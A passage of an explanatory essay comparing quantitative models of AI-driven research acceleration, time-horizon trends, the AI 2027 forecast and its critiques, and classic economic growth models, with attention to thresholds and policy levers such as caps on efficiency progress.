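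Companies could supply better data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes public measures of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute, but not of the rate of efficiency progress.

### Once round the feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* follows a single improvement round the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the steps together, and progress accelerates by itself if

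(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from algorithms) > 1

They put the return to research at 1 because algorithms improved about threefold a year while research inputs grew at about the same rate. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The middle term, the amount by which each index point raises research effort, is unknown. It has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the product to exceed 1.

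A year of threefold progress in algorithms is worth about seven points. At the threshold, those seven points triple research effort, which is as much as companies have been adding each year by hiring and buying chips. AI could then keep up the pace even if the companies stopped expanding.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each point raises productivity by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with its Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic engineers later reported a fourfold gain. That works out to about 9 per cent a point, which makes the product of the three terms about 0.56. The loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself, far less than the five to ten times Naam estimated.

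The 9 per cent is probably too high for the whole period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it comes from a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The figure also covers only engineers' work, which is just part of research. If labour has a weight of one-third and compute two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research effort by only about 3 per cent per point.

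However, an average can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight would have been worth 17 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been increasing and their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

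### Tenfold progress instead of threefold

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that algorithms improve threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list faster estimates but calibrate the model only with the threefold rate. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, uses other rates in their formula and still assumes that research inputs triple every year.

| Progress in algorithms a year | Threshold per index point | Productivity gain needed over 16 points |
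|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 7% | 3.2-fold |
| 60-fold | 4% | 1.9-fold |

Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is tenfold, which lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, worth 9 per cent a point, would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold gain, worth about 4 per cent a point, would not. Both gains are plausible, given that technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. The conclusion therefore changes only if both uncertain numbers are at the higher of their plausible values.

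The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. At that rate, even a twofold gain would be just enough. But the figure measures how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones, which is weak evidence about how fast the best models could improve themselves.

Assuming that research inputs grow threefold may overstate the case for an explosion. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI in November 2026. If all research inputs grew fourfold, tenfold progress in algorithms would put the threshold at 9.3 per cent. A fourfold productivity gain, at 8.7 per cent, would again fall just short. Spending on compute isn't the same as research effort, but this small change in assumed growth would be enough to reverse the answer a second time.

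METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace doesn't settle it either. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Even a reliable figure would be hard to use here, because if AI assistance caused most of the speed-up, research effort grew faster too, and putting only the faster progress into the formula would overstate the return to research.

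Measuring directly what capability adds to research effort would help more. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of the productivity gained from more capable models, and company data on how much compute goes to running AI for research.

### A cap on efficiency progress

Tadepalli suggests that a policymaker who wants to prevent an explosion should target efficiency. In his model, holding the efficiency returns at or below 1 rules out an explosion however fast capability improves. From the central estimate of 1.07, this requires reducing those returns by only about 6 per cent. Slowing capability wouldn't affect long-run acceleration until the capability returns fell below the efficiency returns.

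The small cut depends on the true value being close to the central estimate. Tadepalli says the size of the cut depends on how fast efficiency is growing, and extending his calculation to the ends of his interval shows how strongly. The last two columns use the doubling rule from the growth equation with no duplicated effort, and their unit of time is the length of the first doubling.

| Efficiency returns | Cut needed to reach 1 | Time for ten doublings without the cap | With the cap |
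|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | none | more than 10 | no change |
| 1.07 | about 6% | 8.2 | 10 |
| 2.52 | about 60% | 2.9 | 10 |

If research effort grows at its central rate, a 60 per cent cut means holding efficiency progress to about 2.4-fold a year instead of almost ninefold, which would drastically restrict what AI companies do. The cap goes from easy to meet to very demanding as the difference it would make to the next ten doublings grows.

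A regulator would also have to know which row applied, and the rate of efficiency progress is the most uncertain input in the calibration. A 6 per cent cut would lower the share of Tadepalli's draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56 to 50 per cent, and a 60 per cent cut would lower it to between 2 and 3 per cent. In nearly half of the draws, however, the efficiency returns were below 1 to begin with, so no cut was necessary.

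Two AI companies have discussed a limit on something they can measure more directly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. A limit on loss also wouldn't serve the purpose of Tadepalli's cap, because a company could keep making its models cheaper to run while staying at the same loss.

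### What the two models leave out

Tadepalli's model leaves out the possible shortage of compute for experiments, which is a serious omission. It may also leave out a faster route to an explosion. If AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as an efficiency gain on that task. Because some tasks in the model always remain for humans, Tadepalli considers it unsuited to a world in which AI research is fully automated.

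Cunningham and colleagues' calibration leaves out the falling cost of running AI, on which Tadepalli's conclusion depends. In an appendix, they model it as a second feedback loop. Its strength adds to that of the main loop, so their combined strength could exceed 1 even if the main loop's alone did not. The evidence they cite suggests that this second loop is weak for now. AI agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

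They also leave out a feedback loop through revenue. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but not in their numerical estimates, partly because it would be slower than the software loop. A company's progress could therefore accelerate even while its software loop remained below the threshold.

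The opposite effect is also possible, because algorithms may need ever larger training runs to be useful. In an extreme example from another of Cunningham and colleagues' appendices, better algorithms raise capability only until they need more training compute than is available, after which more research has no effect. They suggest that researchers with a fixed stock of chips might respond by looking for algorithms that work well in small runs, which researchers have had less reason to do while compute was growing.

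Neither verdict is directly about AI's effect on the rest of the world. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. Tadepalli's capability returns have a similar weakness because they come mostly from software and machine learning tasks. Tadepalli also assumes that the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, and uses the pace since 2023. The slower pace from 2019 to 2025, a doubling every 196 days, would lower the returns from 3.45 to about 2.3. That is still above 1, but both figures come from fitting an exponential curve, and other curves fitted to the same data can give very different forecasts.

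## Time horizons and the choice of curve

Tadepalli's calibration assumes that AI's time horizon doubles at a constant rate. Other forecasters have assumed that each doubling takes less time than the last, which makes the horizon infinite within a few years. Both start from METR's measurements, so the threshold between their forecasts comes from their choice of equation.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

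METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks. For each AI model, it fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the chance of success on a task to the time a person needs to do it. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the usual horizon is the time at which this curve crosses 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter because it demands more reliability. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent.

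The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI works on it. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour horizon is closer to what a new freelancer could do in two hours than to what an established employee could.

METR compared several curves for the growth of time horizons between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because growth showed no sign of slowing and small differences in the early data would give very different ceilings.

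### Taking a tenth off each doubling

According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models have a horizon of about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If growth is exponential, every later doubling also takes 3.6 months. Suppose instead that each doubling takes a fraction q less time than the last. If the first takes a time D, then n doublings take

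D × (1 + (1−q) + (1−q)² + … + (1−q)^(n−1)) = D × (1 − (1−q)^n) / q

As n grows, (1−q)^n shrinks to zero, so infinitely many doublings take a total of D/q. If q is a tenth, that is ten times as long as the first doubling, or 36 months.

| Doublings | Horizon | Time if exponential | Time if each doubling is a tenth shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 work weeks | 7.2 months | 6.8 months |
| 6 | 64 work weeks | 21.6 months | 16.9 months |
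| 10 | about 20 work years | 36 months | 23.4 months |
| 20 | about 20,000 work years | 72 months | 31.6 months |
| infinitely many | infinite | never | 36 months |

The shrinking doubling times follow the growth equation with p = 1 − log₂(1−q), which is 1.15 in this example. Any q above zero puts p above 1, so even if each doubling took only 1 per cent less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 30 years. Fitting an exponential therefore assumes that p is exactly at the threshold of 1.

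It is hard to tell from the data which curve is right. After two doublings the curves are only 11 days apart. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent pace.

How much the choice of curve matters depends on the time horizon a decision-maker cares about. The curves' forecasts differ by less than five months if a horizon of 64 work weeks is enough to transform AI research, but by more than a year if it takes a horizon of 20 work years.

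### The AI 2027 forecast and its critics

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of AI becoming superintelligent. They supported it with a forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of their two methods extended the time-horizon trend. Before accounting for AI's help with AI research, Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that the horizon would grow superexponentially, meaning faster than any exponential. This part of the horizon's acceleration was therefore an assumption, not the result of a feedback loop.

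A reasonable argument for that assumption is that someone who can manage a ten-year project can probably manage a twenty-year one, so the later doublings may require few new skills. But the measured tasks give the assumption little support. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, each doubling in length added about the same difficulty. A model that improved steadily would therefore appear to speed up as its horizon passed from 2 to 30 minutes, and then slow down again. This doesn't rule out easier doublings among tasks that take years, because METR doesn't have such tasks.

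The pseudonymous writer titotal attacked the forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). Much of the criticism concerned the superexponential curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response to the critique, says its author had also found the curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero when trying out the code.

Oddly, the time the curve takes to reach an infinite horizon, D/q, doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Critics compared runs of the model with starting horizons from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours, a range of about 20 doublings. At 3.6 months each, 20 extra doublings would delay an exponential forecast by six years. But if each doubling takes a tenth less time than the last, even a run that starts at 15 milliseconds reaches an infinite horizon within three years. The forecasters conceded that this was probably wrong. They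 said they would have thought aggressive superexponential growth much less likely from a lower starting point, so they had in effect tied the curve's settings to the current horizon.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to fix most of them, but maintained that their core conclusions held. They argued that even a flawed model was worth publishing because it showed their reasoning and gave others something to criticise. Lifland released a revised version in June 2025, which titotal thought resolved some of the objections but not most of them.

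The first results were well below the superexponential line. After METR measured GPT-5, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the line required an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to 75 per cent. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. The scenario was too fast, but a forecast out by a third is much more useful than the argument over infinity might suggest.

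### Models that depend less on the curve

The AI Futures Project replaced its original forecast with a fuller model in December 2025 and has revised it several times. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 per cent horizon needed for an "automated coder" from three years to one. An automated coder is an AI that a company would lose all its human software engineers to keep. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

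Time horizons remained an awkward basis for the forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added that disagreement over superexponential growth can lead to "vastly different predictions". They therefore tried two other measures, revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes software engineers).

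In the simplest version of the uplift model, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling were a tenth shorter than the last, the rise would take 18 months. The choice of curve changes the answer by only three months because the target is known and fairly close.

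All three measures gave similar dates for an automated coder. The forecasters still disagreed, with medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. They calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given such a speed-up by that date less than a 4 per cent chance. They now forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also called for a pause or slower development, followed by the international agreement in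 their AI 2040 plan.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model with feedback, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight line through AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in gains per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI performs | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported productivity gains | mid-2028 |

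Choosing a different curve changes the date by at most a year and a half, and the straight line gives an earlier date than the exponential because the two use different data. A government that needs three years to prepare would be late under every method. But the methods aren't independent, since several rely on Anthropic's own surveys or on METR's redacted report. Lifland and colleagues say their explanations of why the earlier model was wrong are highly preliminary.

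The curve matters more for what happens after that date. A simple extrapolation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates whether it compounds from how soon AI will take over AI research, and treats METR's findings as strong evidence of early automation but only moderate evidence of an explosion afterwards. AI labour has already doubled the pace without running out of compute, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage could still appear later.

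### What the newest horizons add

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements on 20 November and warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. The recent doubling time is 3.6 months, much shorter than the 6.4 months (196 days) for 2019 to 2025. A steadily shrinking doubling time would produce that difference, but so would a single change to a faster exponential.

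Most errors in timing people would have little effect on which curve fits the trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole trend up or down without bending it. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would bend it. If METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and recent growth in the horizon would look slower than it was.

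The choice of tasks may matter more than the timing. Models did much worse on the tasks in METR's new set that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean that the real-task horizon lagged by about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the lag would be longer and the benchmark's doubling time would be the wrong one to use.

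### An infinite horizon without infinite intelligence

A machine that makes one mistake in every 100 hours of work has a mean time between failures of 100 hours. If it improves until it never makes a mistake, that figure becomes infinite, but its chance of getting through an hour without a mistake rises only from 99 to 100 per cent. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure.

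If METR's time horizon became infinite, Ord argues, AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the benchmark, however long they were. But it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another AI might do the same tasks with far less compute.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much a time horizon can depend on its definition. The figure, which is more than 800,000 years, comes from comparing how quickly success rates fall with task length for AI and for people. If the horizon is the task length at which the two rates cross, it becomes infinite as soon as AI's success rate falls no faster than people's. A very large or infinite horizon in this sense means that AI keeps its lead over people on longer tasks, which would be important but does not imply unlimited ability.

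### Acceleration that never reaches infinity

In the growth equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this follows from using a power of A, and that other equations behave differently. Suppose A improves at a rate f(A), which is always positive. A small step dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

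If this total is finite, A reaches infinity on that date; otherwise, A stays finite forever. For f(A) = k × A^p, the total is finite only when p is above 1, as before.

Now let f(A) = A × log A, with A₀ above 1. The time needed to reach a level A is log(log A) − log(log A₀), which grows extremely slowly with A but has no upper limit, so A never reaches infinity. Because log A grows exponentially, A itself grows as A₀^(e^t), which is faster than any exponential.

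Ord thinks this equation could describe a population of A AI researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number. The case is narrow, because growth could easily be slower if ideas got harder to find, and replacing log A with (log A)² is enough to make A reach infinity in finite time again.

An estimate of p above 1 doesn't establish that A will become infinite. If A grows at a rate of A × log A, it never reaches infinity, yet a researcher would measure a p above 1 at every stage. The growth exponent at any given level is 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.14 when A is 1,000 and 1.07 when A is a million.

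### The time taken by each trip round the loop

The differential equation also assumes that improvements feed back continuously. In practice, developers have to build and train a better system before it can help with the next one. Ord therefore models progress in rounds, each with its own gain and its own generation time, and proves that A reaches infinity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total.
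- The gains from those rounds add up to infinity.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. Computing speeds were then doubling about every two years. If AI took over the research behind that trend, each doubling would make the AI researchers twice as fast and halve the time to the next. The doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, 0.5 years and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years. The earlier formula, D/q, gives the same total when D is 2 years and q is 0.5, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

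The table compares Solomonoff's loop with two others, all starting from a level of 2. In the second, the rounds shorten in the same way but never take less than three months. In the third, every round takes two years and squares A.

| Year | Solomonoff's loop | Three-month minimum | Squaring every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 32 | 32 | 4 |
| 4 | infinite | 64 | 16 |
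| 6 | – | 16,384 | 256 |
| 10 | – | 1.1 billion | 4.3 billion |

The squaring loop accelerates without limit. Its average doubling time is two years in the first round, one year in the second and six months in the third, the same sequence as Solomonoff's. But those rounds contain one, two and four doublings, so each still lasts two years. Only five rounds fit into ten years, so A remains finite. Falling doubling times are therefore not enough, and A can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time itself approaches zero.

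Whether a process reaches infinity is a poor guide to how fast it will seem to people living through it. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, round n takes 1/n as long as the first round and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has more than 600 digits after four rounds, which together take about twice as long as the first. A never reaches infinity, because the round lengths, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, have no finite total. In the second example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first round and adds only 1/n to A. A reaches infinity after about 100 times the length of the first round, but the first million rounds add only about 14 to it.

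### Which practical conclusions survive

With a minimum generation time, the model no longer predicts a date, t*, at which growth reaches infinity. Rising growth rates do not by themselves imply such a date either. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, growth would be faster than exponential, but Ord points out that continuing the pattern would never produce an infinity. A minimum generation time also makes a model less likely to forecast an extremely fast takeoff, as the AI Futures Project found in August when it changed its model so that developers had to train a new system before they could benefit from better software.

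There is still a case for preparing for very rapid progress. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year without changing the shape of the curve. Ord thinks progress is more likely to start with exponential growth at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortens the research loop, settle into a much faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

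The speed of that second exponential would depend on the shortest achievable loop. If each round doubles A, a minimum loop of six months gives fourfold growth a year, three months gives 16-fold and one month gives about 4,000-fold. All three are on the same side of Ord's threshold, but a regulator who could keep up with fourfold growth would be very unlikely to keep up with 4,000-fold growth.

In Ord's examples, a loop takes decades if it requires a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology, months if it requires better pretraining methods, and seconds if it only changes the software around a fixed model. The fastest loops probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. A slow part of the loop can also make the whole process easier to control, as delayed neutrons do in a nuclear reactor. Companies can already measure their generation times, unlike p, and Ord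 suggests requiring leading AI companies to report them, especially for pretraining and for later training by reinforcement learning.

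## Growth models of the whole economy

The forecasts discussed so far concern AI research. Economists found similar thresholds decades earlier in models of whole economies, and one of those models popularized the phrase "knife edge."

### Saving, capital and the original knife edge

Roy Harrod in 1939 and Evsey Domar in 1946 published models in which every dollar of yearly output requires a fixed amount of capital, v dollars of machines and buildings. If people save and invest a fraction s of their income, capital and output grow at a rate of s/v. A country that saves 12 per cent of its income and needs four dollars of capital per dollar of output grows by 3 per cent a year.

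Steady growth with full employment requires this rate, s/v, to equal the growth rate of the labour force exactly, but nothing in the model makes the two equal. If the labour force also grows by 3 per cent, everyone can have a job. But if saving falls to 10 per cent, capital grows by only 2.5 per cent, and so does employment, because each worker needs a fixed amount of equipment. After 40 years, 18 per cent of the labour force is out of work. If people save too much, machines stand idle instead.

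Robert Solow argued in 1956 that the knife edge came from assuming that firms use capital and labour in fixed proportions. If firms can use less capital per worker when capital is scarce, v changes until s/v equals the growth rate of the labour force. In the example, v falls from 4 to 3.3. If capital earns a third of national income, output per worker ends up about 9 per cent lower than with the higher saving rate, but growth returns to 3 per cent and everyone has a job.

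Solow's paper also contains an example with a different threshold. When the elasticity of substitution is 2, capital replaces labour easily, and capital per worker can keep growing forever if people save enough. Most of the AI models below also depend on this elasticity of substitution.

### How aid agencies used the model

Economists at the World Bank and other aid agencies kept using the fixed-proportions model into the 1990s, even though Domar had said in 1957 that it was never meant to explain long-run growth. They used it to calculate a "financing gap". If a government wants 4 per cent growth and the capital-output ratio, v, is 3.5, it needs to invest 14 per cent of national income. If its people save 8 per cent, aid has to supply the other 6 per cent.

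William Easterly, then at the World Bank, tested this method in 1999. The method assumes that aid raises investment by at least the amount given, and that investment soon raises growth in a fixed proportion. Among 88 countries between 1965 and 1995, investment rose significantly with aid in only 17, and by at least as much as the aid in only six. Only Tunisia passed both tests, and with so many countries one might pass by chance. If the model had been right, aid would have raised Zambia's income per person to more than $20,000, but it was about $600.

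These agencies wanted to know how much aid to give, not whether growth was balanced on a knife edge. Their answer relied on the same fixed proportion that Solow had rejected. An assumption that creates a threshold can therefore mislead a decision-maker who has no interest in the threshold.

### An exponent of exactly one

In Solow's model, income per person can't keep growing without better technology, but the model doesn't explain where better technology comes from. Paul Romer and others filled this gap with "endogenous" growth models, in which researchers produce it. In Romer's 1990 version, L researchers improve technology A at the rate

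dA/dt = k × L × A^p, with p = 1

Charles Jones objected in 1995 that steady growth with a fixed number of researchers requires p to be exactly 1, and that there was no good reason to expect that value. A value of 1 also implies that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had risen about fivefold since 1950, but productivity growth hadn't increased. Jones's semi-endogenous model, from which forecasters took the equation for AI software, sets p below 1.

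Jones could make this argument without measuring p precisely, which would have been difficult because values near 1 give similar growth for a very long time. If technology improves by 2 per cent a year at first and the number of researchers stays fixed, the rate after a century is 1.8 per cent with a p of 0.95 and 2.2 per cent with a p of 1.05.

### Automating production and research

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones apply these ideas to AI. They treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago, and ask what happens when machines take over tasks in research as well as production.

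The simplest case has an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do, b the share of research tasks, and r the returns to research across the economy. If better technology raises output in proportion and the population is constant, their condition for explosive growth becomes

a + r × b > 1

The term a measures the feedback through capital, in which machines produce output that pays for more machines. The term r × b measures the feedback through ideas, in which machines do research that makes all production more efficient.

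Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.32 for r in the American economy. At that value, automating all research isn't enough by itself, and machines would also have to do more than 68 per cent of production tasks. If machines do the same share of research and production tasks, that share has to exceed about 76 per cent. If r is above 1, as some estimates for software suggest, automating research would be enough without automating any production.

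If the elasticity is below 1, growth depends instead on whether any essential tasks stay with people permanently. If some do, then once machines have become extremely productive at the other tasks, output can grow only as fast as people improve at theirs. This is the Baumol effect from Tadepalli's model, applied to a whole economy.

If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth can be steady. In an example from Aghion and colleagues with an elasticity of ½, automating 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year eventually produces 2 per cent annual growth. Machines end up doing almost everything, but capital earns only about a third of income because the few remaining human tasks are so valuable. Automating those tasks faster would raise growth, and automating all of them could make it explosive.

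### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked in American data for signs of a "singularity", meaning growth that rises without bound. The cost of computing fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014, but this alone implied little about the wider economy, which also depends on labour, energy and materials.

The conclusion of Nordhaus's model depends on the assumed elasticity of substitution between information and other inputs in production. Growth can rise without bound only if this elasticity is above 1, as with compute and labour in AI research. Consumers' choices can also raise growth, but only to the rate of the fastest-improving sector.

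Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which labour is constant, the elasticity is 1.25 and capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year. Capital's share of income rises and growth accelerates, even though the pace of innovation never changes. Once machines do nearly all the work, the growth rate roughly doubles every seven years, but output never becomes infinite on any particular date.

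Nordhaus compared six predictions of this kind with the data, and four had the wrong sign. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the work, gives two of the six. One was that productivity growth should be speeding up, but it was slowing. The other was that capital's share of income should be approaching 100 per cent. According to the summary, Nordhaus concluded that a singularity wouldn't come before 2100.

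Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a smaller share of spending, which implies an elasticity below 1.

These tests are good evidence that computers hadn't started an explosion by the 2010s. They are weaker evidence about AI that can replace most workers, because the elasticity could change when computers can do more kinds of work.

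### When two weak loops become strong together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. For instance, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips run more automated researchers. The resulting growth in output also funds more research.

Their condition for explosive growth is that the largest eigenvalue of a matrix exceeds 1. The matrix is a table of how strongly an improvement in each technology feeds into each of the others. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a combination of improvements whose proportions it leaves unchanged. If the largest eigenvalue is above 1, the corresponding combination grows with each pass through the feedback loops.

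In an illustrative two-sector example, AI does all software research, where returns are 0.8, and 5 per cent of chip research, where returns are 5. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated returns of about 5 for chips. A 1 per cent improvement in either software or chips provides 1 per cent more AI researchers. Those researchers improve software by 0.8 per cent. They raise chip research effort by only 0.05 per cent, but with returns of 5 this improves chips by 0.25 per cent.

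| | After a 1% gain in software | After a 1% gain in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Further gain in software | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Further gain in chips | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Suppose software improves by 0.8 per cent and chips by 0.25 per cent. Together they provide 1.05 per cent more AI researchers, who improve software by 0.84 per cent and chips by 0.2625 per cent. Both gains are 1.05 times as large as before, so the largest eigenvalue is 1.05 and growth explodes, even though software alone is below the threshold. If AI did only 3 per cent of chip research, the eigenvalue would be 0.95 and growth would slow.

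An estimate of r below 1 for software therefore doesn't rule out an explosion once AI also helps with hardware. The regime depends on how much research AI does outside software, and a difference of a few percentage points can change it. But the eigenvalue doesn't show when an explosion would happen, and this example ignores the years it takes to make and install better chips.

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough. That condition matters because the most detailed study of past automation found that tasks not yet automated slowed growth for decades.

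### Weak links in the American economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied American automation since 1950. They call tasks "weak links" when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, because output then depends mainly on the tasks the economy does worst. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs, but economic growth came mostly from giving machines new tasks. If automation had stopped spreading in 1950, productivity in the private business sector would have grown 87 per cent less by 2023.

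Nobody has records of when each task became automated, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated they were in each period. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated advantage of machines in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They first ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share c of costs, output is multiplied by

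(1/(1−c))^(σ/(1−σ))

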